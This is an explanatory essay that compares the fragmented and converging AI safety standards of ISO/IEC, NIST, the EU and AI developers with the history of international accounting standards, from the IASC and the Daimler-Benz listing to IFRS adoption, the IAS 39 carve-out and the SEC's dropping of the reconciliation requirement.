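# Fragmentation and convergence of AI safety standards, judged by the history of accounting standards

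## Standards, assurance and what convergence means

A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance that a recognised body issues for repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Accounting standards govern how a company calculates and reports its profit, assets and debts. AI safety standards, which are much newer, cover matters such as how a developer assesses the risks of an AI system, tests it and reports accidents.

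Several groups are writing AI safety standards at once: the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European standards bodies, and the companies that build the systems. Standards are fragmented when several bodies or jurisdictions set different requirements for the same activity. They converge when separate sets of standards come to require the same things, whether or not their wording matches. Nobody yet knows whether AI safety standards will converge, or how much harder their differences will make it for a regulator, customer or researcher to judge whether a system is safe. Accounting has a long record on both points, because accountants and regulators have tried to bring national accounting rules together since 1973. They achieved common standards in much of the world and one lasting act of recognition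 by the United States, but the rules then began to diverge again.

### Laws, standards, frameworks and policies

In everyday talk "standard" can mean almost any written rule. Four kinds of document need separating, because they bind different people.

| Document | Example in accounting | Example in AI | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | The EU's AI Act | Everyone within its scope |
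| Standard | A US or international accounting standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI | Nobody, until a law or contract cites it |
| Voluntary framework | The international accounting board's guidance on the commentary that managers publish with the accounts | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody |
| Company policy | A firm's choice among the permitted ways to write down the value of its machines | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company itself, unless a law refers to it |

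A document can move between rows without any change to its text. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a Croatian standards body's list of official vocabulary, describes the usual route, in which a regulation incorporates a standard's content or refers to it. US accounting took a similar route. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has the legal power to prescribe how listed companies keep their accounts, but since 1973 it has relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to set the standards. The SEC (2003) renewed that choice in a policy statement, so companies that file accounts with it must follow FASB's standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise".

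Standard-setters also differ in what they mean by "agreed". ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) makes consensus part of the definition of a standard, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus need not be unanimous, but a determined minority can hold up a text. FASB does not need consensus, since US law requires it to have procedures that allow prompt decisions by majority vote. Some FASB standards might therefore not strictly meet ISO's definition. The looser sense of "agreed", in which a recognised body agrees on requirements by its own procedure, covers both.

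### Who writes the rules

FASB writes US GAAP, the accounting rules for US companies. At the time of the 2003 statement, it had seven full-time members, whom a parent foundation appointed after hearing the SEC's views. To earn the SEC's recognition under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a private body must, among other things, consider how far international convergence is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest", but the Act does not require convergence. The SEC also noted that the Act does not limit how many private bodies it may recognise.

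The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), founded in 2001, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Its members are independent experts who have set standards or prepared, audited or used accounts. The trustees of its parent, the IFRS Foundation, appoint them, and a Monitoring Board links the trustees to public authorities. The Foundation counts more than 140 jurisdictions that require companies to use the standards, but the IASB cannot compel anyone to use them. A jurisdiction brings a standard into force by formally approving it (endorsement), and may remove a passage it rejects (a carve-out).

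On the AI side, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. They created a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute supplies the committee's secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists working group leaders from the Canadian, American, Irish, Japanese and Chinese national bodies, so SC 42 is one place where American and Chinese experts draft AI standards together.

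NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements, tests and guidelines but cannot punish a company that ignores them. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that NIST's AI framework has no official certificate.

CEN and CENELEC are two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises. CENELEC covers electrical technology and CEN covers most other fields. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its main task is to write harmonised standards, which in EU law are European standards that the European Commission requests to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as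 observers and do not draft the standards.

Lastly, AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Each company writes and applies its own framework and can amend it.

### From requirement to certificate

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its terms. Suppose a standard limits a medical chatbot to recommending a dangerous dose in answer to at most one of 1,000 set questions.

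That sentence is the requirement. Testing determines a characteristic of the system by a set procedure, in this case putting the 1,000 questions to the chatbot and counting the dangerous answers. In an audit, auditors gather relevant information, such as the test records and proof that the tested version is the one on sale, and evaluate objectively how far the chatbot meets the requirement. Somebody then decides whether it passes and issues a statement to that effect. The statement is called a declaration if it comes from the developer, and certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the developer and has no interest in the system as a user. Accreditation is official approval of the certifier as competent, impartial and consistent.

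An assessor counts as independent here only if it is a third party, meaning a body on neither the developer's side nor the customer's. An outside consultant who works for the developer and under its control is carrying out what ISO/IEC calls a first-party activity, just as the developer's own staff would be. A customer who checks a supplier is a second party, and so is a regulator acting for consumers.

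The certificate is the first step that gives an outsider assurance. The tests and the audit happen inside the developer or between the developer and its auditor, and the public rarely sees the records. A declaration is public, but it rests on the developer's word. Accreditation gives outsiders a reason to believe the certifier, but adds no information about the chatbot. Trust in the accreditor rests in turn on government authority, market acceptance or assessment by other accreditors. The accreditors' international association, IAF, closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on the archived site that hosts its *What is certification?* (2021). The site refers readers to a body named Global Accreditation Cooperation.

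The chain already exists for ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 wrote the standard, and private firms audit and certify companies against it, since ISO does neither. In January 2026 the UK's national accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution to issue the certificates, the first such approval under its scheme. CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. A certificate is an outside auditor's confirmation that the company has a process for finding and managing AI risks. It is not evidence that ChatGPT answers accurately or that Claude resists misuse, because the standard's requirements concern management.

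So every link can be sound and the outsider may still learn little about safety. Safety assurance requires evidence and argument that give someone outside the developer justified confidence that an AI system is acceptably safe. A certificate contributes to that confidence only as far as its requirements concern the danger in question. ISO/IEC also warns that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee by itself.

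Accounting has a similar chain. US GAAP sets the requirements, and the company prepares its accounts. An independent firm examines the accounts and signs an opinion (accountants call the two steps together an "audit"), and a public board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Investors have one advantage over the customers of a certified AI developer. They receive the accounts as well as the opinion, so they can analyze the figures themselves, while the customers usually see only the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

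### Four outcomes that people confuse

Two sets of rules can "line up" in four different ways. Suppose a rule requires developers to report a serious incident within a certain number of days, and one developer sells the same system in countries A and B.

Identical rules are the simplest case. If countries A and B both require developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, one procedure can serve for both, provided the countries define "serious" the same way and start counting from the same event. If A counts from the day of the incident and B from the day the developer learned of it, the deadlines can fall on different dates.

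Rules are equivalent when they lead to the same result despite different wording. Suppose A requires a report within 15 calendar days and B within ten working days. Ten working days normally take at most 14 calendar days, so a developer that satisfies B also satisfies A. But one public holiday can extend that to 17 days, so a report can be on time in B and late in A. Equivalence always depends on someone judging whether such differences matter, and people can contest that judgement.

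Under recognition, the rules stay different and a regulator accepts compliance with the foreign one. A keeps its 15-day deadline and B keeps its 30-day deadline. If each accepts reports that met the other's deadline, the arrangement is mutual recognition; if only one does, it is plain recognition. Either way, the developer may be able to follow a single rule. B's regulator loses nothing by accepting reports on A's schedule, but A's regulator may wait twice as long as its own law allows if it accepts reports on B's. Recognition also encourages regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a transaction, product or location so that the more lenient of two rule sets applies. For example, a developer might move its headquarters to B.

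A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. It would put A's and B's clauses on incident reports side by side, so the developer would find both more quickly but still have two deadlines to meet. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observed in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a NIST report on cybersecurity and privacy rules, that many crosswalks leave out how the paired items relate. A reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent or only overlap, or whether one is a precondition of the other. NIST also cautions that including an AI crosswalk in its *Crosswalk Documents* does not imply that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

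Rules converge when they become identical or equivalent. Recognition saves companies work but leaves the rules different, and a crosswalk maps the rules to each other without changing them.

Official definitions draw these distinctions slightly differently, which causes some of the confusion. Electropedia's *equivalence* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines two different results of checks as equivalent if they give the same level of assurance about the same requirements. Electropedia's *recognition* (2013) also concerns results, in this case accepting one that another body has produced. In that narrower sense, A could keep its 15-day rule for everyone and let an auditor in B check who obeys it. Mutual recognition agreements can cover rules, test results or both. ISO (1976) used "harmonised" for standards from different bodies that were "technically identical or recognized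 as technically equivalent in practice", but in EU law the word now means that the Commission requested the standard.

Real incident rules are more complicated than the invented one. The AI Act's rule, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists two shorter limits: ten days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. To judge whether another country's rule is equivalent, someone would have to compare three deadlines, a trigger and a definition.

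### Why accounting is a useful test case

In both accounting and AI, much of the knowledge needed to write good rules is outside government. The SEC cited the private sector's expertise and resources as its reason for relying on FASB in 1973, and the EU now leaves the technical detail of the AI Act largely to CEN and CENELEC. Public authorities then enforce, or can choose to enforce, what the experts write. In both fields, large firms also work across borders and face several sets of rules at once. CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard for AI quality management. It thinks large companies can absorb the duplication but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. Companies and investors made much the same complaint about accounting for decades, and researchers have had time to measure what common accounting rules changed.

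The most obvious limit of the comparison is that accounts describe a firm, while safety standards are meant to prevent harm. If two countries calculate a company's profit differently, the company is still the same, and much of the damage can be repaired afterwards with a reconciliation, a statement that recalculates profit and equity under a second set of accounting rules and explains the differences. Safety testing has no real equivalent. If one country requires developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and another does not, no later calculation will supply the result of a test that nobody ran, and by then the model may be in use. A gap between safety standards, or a mistake in a shared one, can therefore do far more harm than its accounting equivalent.

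## Accounting before common rules, 1973–2001

In the early 1990s, a German company and an American one with identical factories, sales and debts could report very different profits. One reason was that companies in the two countries relied on different sources of funding. *Anatomy of a Governance Transformation* (Logue and Seward, 2000) reports that German companies borrowed $4.20 from banks for every dollar they raised in the capital markets, while American companies borrowed 85 cents. A bank that lends heavily to a company can ask its managers for figures directly, and German bankers often sat on the board that supervised them. Lenders want published accounts to be cautious, because a company that understates its profit pays out less in dividends and keeps more to repay its loans. Shareholders without a board seat rely mainly on the published accounts, and they want to know what the company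 earned that year.

Tax law widened the gap. In Germany a company could claim some tax deductions only if it also entered them in its published accounts, which lowered its reported profit. American companies mostly calculated their taxable profit separately. Legal tradition mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of finance, because law, finance and accounting had probably shaped one another for a long time. Germany's accounting rules were part of its Commercial Code, a statute, while in the United States a private board wrote them with investors in mind. Logue and Seward cite research that found less developed capital markets in countries without a common-law tradition and strong shareholder protection.

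A company that listed its shares abroad had to deal with two sets of rules. The SEC let foreign companies keep their home accounts, but those that sold shares to the American public had to add a reconciliation to US GAAP, and many stayed away. In *International Developments*, a 2016 speech, Higgins, a senior SEC official, recalls that the agency's staff found in 1987 that differences in accounting and disclosure rules deterred foreign companies, as did the fear of American lawsuits. Foreign companies that already had American shareholders often left them out when offering new shares to existing owners, because including them would have meant registering the offer with the SEC. Rules meant to protect American investors thus led companies to exclude them from these offers.

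### Daimler-Benz in 1993

On 5 October 1993 Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, became the first German company to list on the New York Stock Exchange. For that year it reported a profit of DM 615 million under German rules and a loss of DM 1,839 million under US GAAP. German shareholders could expect a dividend of DM 8 a share. The Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) gave American readers the US GAAP figure.

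Most of the explanation lies in provisions, which are amounts a company sets aside for expected costs. Creating a provision reduces that year's profit, and releasing it later, if the money is not needed, adds to profit. If a company sets aside DM 100 million in a good year and releases it in a bad one, it reports DM 100 million less profit in the good year and DM 100 million more in the bad year than it would under rules that did not allow the provision. Total profit over the two years is the same, but the provision makes the company look much steadier. German law allowed far more of these provisions than US GAAP did.

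Daimler-Benz's annual report for 1993, *Positioning for the future*, says the company changed its German accounting methods that year to bring them closer to US GAAP, which produced a one-time gain of DM 2,603 million before tax. Of this, DM 1,935 million came from provisions for future expenses, staff benefits and maintenance, DM 445 million from valuing customers' debts differently, and DM 223 million from revaluing stocks of goods in countries with high inflation. The following year's report, *People are our future*, says the US figure for 1993 excluded such non-recurring income. The step towards American rules therefore helped produce a profit under German rules in a year when the company made a loss under American ones.

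The one-time gain does not explain the whole difference, because it is a pre-tax figure and several other items also had an effect. The company's notes to its two reports describe the main items.

| Item | German rules | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Allowed for a wide range of possible costs | Allowed for far fewer; the excess counts as equity |
| Goodwill (the part of a takeover price above the value of the assets bought) | Deduct from equity at once, or write off, generally over 5 to 15 years | Write off over at most 40 years |
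| Pensions | Calculate the obligation with the 6% interest rate in tax law | Use actual interest rates and expected pay rises, and include retirees' health care |
| Foreign currency and financial contracts | Record losses not yet realised, but not gains | Record both |
| Long-term contracts | Record the profit when the work is complete | Record it as the work proceeds |
| Deferred tax assets (tax savings expected later) | Record only those that arise from combining the group's accounts | Also record those from past losses and from differences in valuation |

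None of these rows involves an error or deception. When Daimler-Benz bought control of the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker in 1993, for instance, it deducted DM 841 million of the price directly from equity, as German rules permitted, so the sum never reduced its profit. US GAAP required companies to charge goodwill against profit over a period of years. The two methods gave nearly the same result on long-term contracts, because most of the group's customers paid in stages and it recorded profit in stages too.

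In the same reconciliation, removing the excess provisions added DM 5.8 billion to the company's equity under US GAAP. A year later the profit gap had reversed, with profits of DM 895 million under German rules and about DM 1.1 billion under American ones. Investors could not apply a standard correction to profits reported under German rules, because the difference from US profits was not consistent.

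Logue and Seward prefer the American figure because under US rules companies have fewer reserves in which to hide profits in good years and draw on in bad ones. That is a good argument for a shareholder, and Daimler-Benz itself said that leading analysts relied mainly on the US figures. The company also conceded that its operating loss of DM 3.3 billion reflected the year's business more clearly than the profit it had reported. But this was one company in a year of recession, a large takeover and a change of methods. The gap was much smaller in 1994, which is another reason not to treat the 1993 figures as typical.

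### A committee that allowed almost everything

In 1973, professional accounting bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) to write standards that companies could use anywhere. The IASC's *Statement of Intent* (1990) lists both Germany and the United States on its board, along with Jordan, Japan and South Africa. The committee could not compel anyone to use its standards, so to make them attractive it often permitted more than one treatment of the same transaction.

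Suppose two companies each earn 50 million a year, and each pays 100 million for goodwill in a takeover. One deducts the 100 million from equity at once and reports a profit of 50 million. The other writes it off over ten years and reports 40 million. Under a standard that permits both methods, both comply. A country could easily support such a standard, because its companies usually didn't have to change their accounting. For the same reason, an investor learned little from hearing that a company complied.

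Few countries replaced their own rules with the committee's standards. Davies (2025), in *"America First" Accounting Standards?*, describes adoption in the 1980s and 1990s as patchy and limited to a few smaller countries, while the United States, Britain and Japan kept their national rules. Permissive standards won the committee members and goodwill, but a large country with a working system had no reason to switch to vaguer rules.

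In January 1989 the committee began to remove options with a draft on the comparability of accounts, which dealt with 29 issues. After receiving comments, the board approved a revised plan in June 1990 and ten revised standards in November 1993. The standards took effect at the start of 1995. The process took six years because every option was the national practice of some member country, and companies there would have to change their accounts if they wanted to comply once it was removed.

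### The regulators' conditions

The committee accepted that drawback because it wanted the approval of securities regulators, who decide which accounts a foreign company may use to list its shares. Regulators had little to gain from accepting standards that let two companies account for the same takeover differently. UNCTAD's *Review of Important Current Developments at the Global Level* (1994) accordingly describes the effort to reduce the options together with the effort to get regulators to use the standards.

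In 1995 the IASC agreed with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members include the SEC, to complete a core set of standards. IOSCO would then consider endorsing them for companies that raised money or listed shares outside their home country. For the first time the committee had a defined list of work and an outside body to judge the result.

The IASC had a deadline of April 1998, and by 1997 it was short of time. Its staff proposed to fill a gap by adopting standards from FASB, the American board. Paul Pacter, an IASC project manager, told the Journal of Accountancy (1997) that the committee had never adopted another country's standards. The IASC board eventually wrote its own text, but the proposal was a sensible way to try to win over the SEC, the regulator whose approval mattered most. According to CFO's *International standard all for one or none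 for all* (1998), SEC commissioner Isaac Hunt warned that acceptance was "not a foregone conclusion" and should depend on what the finished standards contained.

International agreement came more easily on how a company should describe its business than on how it should calculate its profit. The SEC accepted certain individual international accounting standards during the 1990s, and its *Concept Release* (2000) notes that it had recently adopted IOSCO's standards for the parts of a foreign company's disclosure outside the financial statements.

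In 2000, IOSCO recommended that its members let multinational companies use 30 selected IASC standards for listings and share offerings abroad. But it also listed unresolved issues on which a national regulator could still demand extra disclosure, a particular interpretation or a reconciliation. The SEC could therefore support the recommendation and keep its own requirement unchanged.

The endorsement had little immediate legal effect. Accountancy Age's *On the restructuring of the IASC* pointed out at the time that all of IOSCO's major members except the United States and Canada already accepted the standards for foreign listings without conditions, and that the endorsement had no direct effect on national law. A regulator's permission also does not oblige any company to use a standard, which helps explain why, according to Pacter, few countries had adopted the standards by 2001. Pacter,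 by then a former member of the international board, still called the endorsement one of two events that transformed the standards' fortunes, along with the European Union's 2002 decision to require them, in the Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013). AICD's *Abacus Flying the standard at last*, an Australian commentary, read the endorsement as approval of the committee's direction more than of its answers.

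The regulators also approved of a plan to replace the committee. IAS Plus' *International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC)* reports that the IASC had concluded in 1997 that it could not bring national and international standards together without changing its structure. Its board members worked part-time, and their national bodies had not necessarily chosen them for technical skill. The IASC board voted unanimously for the reform in December 1999, and the member bodies agreed in May 2000. The IASB took over in 2001, with mostly full-time members. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, chaired the trustees who appointed them, and Davies thinks the founders hoped his standing would help persuade the SEC.

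FASB's chairman, Ed Jenkins, noted with approval that the new board resembled FASB. Replacing national delegates with independent experts removed one reason for the many options. A delegate who represents a national profession has to explain to colleagues at home why a practice of theirs was dropped, whereas an independent expert can be outvoted or change position without embarrassing a national body.

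### Recognition between the United States and Canada

While the IASC worked towards common rules, the SEC explored recognition, in which each country's regulator accepts documents that a company has prepared under its home rules. In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on whether recognition or a single set of disclosure rules would be the better way to make it easier to sell shares in several countries at once. It suggested the United States, Britain and Canada as the first participants in recognition. Most respondents preferred recognition, chiefly because it would be easier to introduce. The law professor Mahoney (1991) likewise argued that the rules of the market closest to a transaction should govern it and that other countries should give effect to them.

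Only Canada joined the SEC's multijurisdictional disclosure system, which the SEC adopted in 1991 alongside a matching Canadian scheme. An eligible company could sell securities across the border using the documents its home regulator required. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) sets out the conditions for the form with the widest use. A Canadian company needed three years of reporting to a Canadian regulator and shares worth at least C$360 million, including at least C$75 million held by outside investors.

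The SEC's chairman, Breeden (1991), explained the choice of Canada as partner in *Opening Statement by Richard C. Breeden, Chairman*, citing its strong regulatory tradition and highly developed accounting standards. Canadian companies were also the largest group of foreign companies on American public markets, with more than 100 listed. Yet the SEC kept the reconciliation requirement for shares and riskier debt. Breeden had little doubt about the quality of Canadian accounts, but investors choose between shares by comparing earnings, and the two countries' rules could produce different earnings. The SEC dropped the requirement for safe debt, where the main question is whether the borrower can repay. Breeden proposed that the remaining requirement should lapse after two years, but for shares it lasted longer. He also hoped that the countries would eventually recognise each other's entire systems.

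The SEC never extended the full system to Britain or any other country, and Higgins argues that there was little need to. No more than 150 companies filed annual reports under it in any year, and many large Canadian companies that might have qualified did not use it. From 1990, the SEC's Rule 144A also gave foreign companies an easier way to raise money from large American institutions, without a public offering. Truly global public offerings were also rare.

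That account is persuasive about demand, but it leaves out a likely reason for the low numbers. Companies selling shares still had to pay for a reconciliation, so the system saved them less than its name suggests. Extending it would also have been riskier than starting it. If the SEC had fully recognized German accounts, Daimler-Benz could have offered shares in New York while reporting a DM 615 million profit, without also giving the figure under American rules. In 2007 the SEC dropped the reconciliation for foreign companies, but only for those that used the IASB's standards.

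## Joint rule-writing and mutual recognition in accounting, 2002–2008

Between 2002 and 2008, public authorities and standard-setters tried three approaches to differences between accounting rules. The EU required its listed companies to use IFRS, FASB and the IASB agreed to bring their standards together, and the SEC accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a reconciliation. The EU's law came first and gave FASB and the SEC a reason to act, because until then few large economies had used the international standards.

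### Adoption by law

EU leaders had set 2005 as the deadline for a single market in financial services, but listed companies still reported under national rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) therefore required every EU company with shares or bonds on a regulated EU market to use IFRS for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005.

The requirement covered only consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. Each member state could decide whether to extend IFRS to the parent's own accounts and to unlisted companies. Germany could have groups report to investors under IFRS while keeping its national rules for the single-company accounts that determined tax and dividends. Member states could also delay the requirement until 2007 for companies that had listed only bonds, and for companies listed outside the EU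 that already used other internationally accepted standards (in practice, mainly US GAAP).

The EU wanted its companies to be able to list anywhere in the world with one set of accounts, so writing its own standards would have defeated the purpose. But it was now relying on the IASB, a private board it did not control, and the regulation covered standards the board had not yet written. As a safeguard, the EU required each standard to be endorsed before it became law. After the IASB issues a standard, a committee of technical experts advises the European Commission, and a committee of member states' representatives votes on the Commission's proposal. If the Commission adopts the standard, it publishes the text as an EU regulation in every official language.

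The Commission may adopt a standard only if it is consistent with accounts that give a true and fair view, produces understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable information, and is "conducive to the European public good". The regulation does not define that last phrase, so the Commission has wide discretion to refuse a standard, but the regulation gives it no power to write a replacement.

### The carve-out from IAS 39

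The first serious test came before any company had to comply, when two parts of IAS 39 met strong opposition in Europe. IAS 39 was the international standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives.

One was an option to record any financial asset or debt at fair value, which is roughly its market price. Suppose a bank has issued bonds for 100 million, and their price falls to 90 million because investors begin to doubt that it will repay them. A bank that had chosen the option would record a debt of 90 million and a gain of 10 million, because its own credit had worsened. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors worried about this use of the option on a company's own debts.

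The other part concerned hedging. Customers can withdraw money from a current account on any day, but most leave some there for years, so banks treat this money as long-term funding and buy derivatives to hedge against changes in interest rates. Under IAS 39 they had to record the derivatives at market value and the deposits at the amount owed, so a change in interest rates could make reported profit jump even if the bank was well protected. Hedge accounting removes such jumps by recording the two sides of a hedge together, but IAS 39 did not allow it for a whole portfolio of these deposits. Many European banks said they would have to make costly changes to their accounting systems and to the way they managed interest-rate risk.

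According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum of the Commission Services* (2004), the Commission considered postponing the standard, exempting banks from it, or adopting it without the disputed passages. Postponement would have left more than 7,000 listed companies without common rules on financial instruments in 2005 and rewarded companies that had prepared late. Only a few member states supported exempting banks. In November 2004 the Commission adopted the standard with two carve-outs. It removed text without adding any, according to its own questions and answers, which the financial news service Mondo Visione republished.

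The legal basis was thin. The Commission's staff conceded that the 2002 regulation was designed for adopting or rejecting whole standards, but argued that the Commission could split a standard that covered several separable subjects, since otherwise the IASB could bind it by putting many subjects into one document. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2086/2004* (2004) accordingly describes the excluded provisions as "completely autonomous, distinct and separate from the rest of the standard". Yet the Commission removed the fair value option for debts by cutting the words "or financial liability" from the middle of a sentence. The staff's argument is reasonable for the option as a whole, which the IASB had added only in December 2003, but it could justify removing almost anything.

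Under the fair value carve-out, a company that followed the EU's stricter rule still complied with IFRS as the IASB had written them, because they did not require companies to use the fair value option. The hedging carve-out made the EU's rule looser, so a bank that used it no longer complied with the IASB's version. Banks could still follow the full hedging rules, and a member state could require them to.

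The Commission hoped to adopt the whole standard by about the end of 2005. The IASB did narrow the fair value option that year, and the Commission then restored it. The IASB had already proposed the restriction in April 2004, before the carve-out, so later European pressure does not fully explain the change. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) on Financial instruments* (2005) acknowledges part of this, saying that the board was working on an amendment when the Commission acted. The hedging carve-out proved much harder to end. The Commission had introduced it as a temporary measure, but the EU's accounting advisory group was still discussing it sixteen years later, in a paper of October 2020 (EFRAG, 2020).

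### Convergence by agreement

In September 2002, two months after the EU passed its regulation, FASB and the IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), they promised to use their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable", and to coordinate future work to keep them compatible. They would start with a short project on differences that looked easy to remove and handle larger ones through parallel projects. Each board kept its right to decide, and the agreement contained no penalty for failure.

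"Compatible" was a weaker aim than "identical". Pacter explained in the Journal of Accountancy that people generally took "compatible" to mean that a company complying with US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. If IFRS permits methods A and B and US GAAP permits only A, every company that follows US GAAP also satisfies IFRS, but an investor cannot directly compare an American company with a European one that uses B.

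Under the boards' best-known working rule, as Pacter describes it, if one board had the clearly preferable standard, the other would adopt it, and if both standards were poor, the boards would write a better one together. This rule is not in the agreement, which mentions only "common, high-quality solutions". For the first batch of differences, FASB's staff led work on nine items and the IASB on eight, according to *FASB, IASB Study Convergence Items* in the American pensions magazine PLANSPONSOR.

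Both boards gave way. The IASB adopted the American approach to borrowing costs. If a company pays 5 million in interest while it builds a factory, it must add the 5 million to the cost of the factory and spread it over the factory's life. IFRS had previously let it choose to deduct the whole sum from profit at once instead. The IASB also moved towards the American rules on how companies report on their separate lines of business. FASB accepted the international treatment of research projects that a company acquires in a takeover. It also introduced a fair value option, an idea that had alarmed European banking supervisors.

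Choosing the better of two rules takes little work, because the rule already exists and only one side's companies have to change. But it does little for investors if both rules are bad. In *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006), FASB and the IASB concluded that removing differences between two standards that both needed significant improvement was not the best use of their resources. They kept a short list of differences to examine, but shifted their main effort to 11 large topics where they aimed to develop new common standards.

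The goals for 2008 were modest. For revenue recognition, which determines when a company may count a sale, the boards promised one or more consultation documents. For leases, they promised only to decide on the scope and timing of a possible project. They said that they could not finish many of the topics by 2008 and that "measurable progress" would be enough. The phrase was meant for the SEC, which had made such progress one of its conditions for ending the reconciliation.

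The change of method was a sensible way to improve the rules, but it made convergence more fragile. A board that adopts an existing standard can see how it has worked in practice. Two boards writing a new one must agree on each important point, consult companies and investors on both sides of the Atlantic, and then resist pressure to amend their own versions. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, observed in 2007 that the two boards' versions differed even in the standards they had issued jointly since Norwalk.

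By September 2008 FASB and IASB had completed common standards on one of the 11 topics, takeovers. Their progress report, *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), gives 2011 as the target for revenue, leases and several others. The boards had dropped intangible assets from their active plans and postponed work on government grants and on falls in the value of assets. FASB also planned to review its remaining short-term projects, because the United States might soon allow or require its own companies to use IFRS, which would leave little point in repairing American rules one by one.

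### Recognition by the SEC

The SEC ended the reconciliation before the boards had finished their work. In 2005, its chief accountant published a "roadmap" for ending it. The agency proposed the change in July 2007 and approved it that November. The rule, the SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), took effect in March 2008, in time for many companies' 2007 accounts.

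A foreign company could leave out the reconciliation to US GAAP only if it stated explicitly and without reservation that its accounts complied with IFRS as issued by the IASB, and its auditor confirmed this without qualification. The rule did not apply to American companies.

Many respondents asked the SEC to accept local versions of IFRS too, especially the EU's. The SEC refused, saying that accepting them would do less to encourage a single set of global standards. It made an exception for European companies that had already used the hedging carve-out in their American filings. For two financial years, they could reconcile their accounts to the IASB's version instead of to US GAAP.

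In 2007 this condition burdened very few companies. The European Commission told the SEC that the carve-out had "no practical significance" for the vast majority of EU companies listed in the United States, and Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds said they did not use it. The condition mattered mainly for the future, because a government that altered a standard might now cause its own companies to lose their easier access to American investors. Some companies warned that if the EU rejected a new standard or endorsed it late, they might be unable to comply with both versions.

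The SEC also considered whether it could trust the IASB. The board's parent foundation depended partly on voluntary donations from fewer than 200 companies and organisations. Congress had heard in 2002 that when Volcker sought a $500,000 donation from the energy company Enron, its executives asked their auditors how much influence the money would buy. The SEC noted that the foundation was moving towards compulsory levies and national payments, and it joined the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and IOSCO in planning what became the Monitoring Board. It did not require the foundation to complete either reform first.

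The SEC received about 125 letters. Most of those that addressed the general aim supported common standards, but some large investors and analysts thought the SEC was moving too soon. The CFA Institute (2007), which represents investment professionals, listed six things that should happen first. It wanted the IASB to fill the gaps in its standards, remove most major differences from US GAAP, and end its pause on making new standards compulsory. It also wanted companies and auditors to gain more experience with IFRS, regulators to have a tested way to enforce those standards uniformly, and the IASB to have independent funding and more members with a background in investment. The institute thought significant progress was possible within three to five years.

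Its most interesting argument was that the prospect of ending the reconciliation gave the IASB and European authorities a strong reason to keep converging, and ending it early would remove that reason. The SEC replied that investors' demand for comparable accounts would keep the boards working together, and it declined to make any particular degree of convergence a condition. Financial Executives International (2007) made a better case for the SEC's position by pointing out that nobody had defined how much convergence would be enough. But the SEC was only predicting that the boards would keep working together. Once companies had stopped preparing reconciliations, it could not easily threaten to bring them back whenever the boards slowed down.

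Critics also objected that investors would lose information, since many reconciliations still showed large differences in profit. The SEC accepted that some investors would lose something they used, but answered that a reconciliation had never fully replaced accounts under US GAAP, and that some of the differences came from old transactions or a company's own choices, not from current conflicts between the rules. It also acknowledged that accounts might become less comparable even if no standard changed. Some companies had chosen the methods within IFRS that matched US GAAP just to avoid disclosing a difference, and without the reconciliation they could choose other methods. Researchers later used market data to study what investors had lost.

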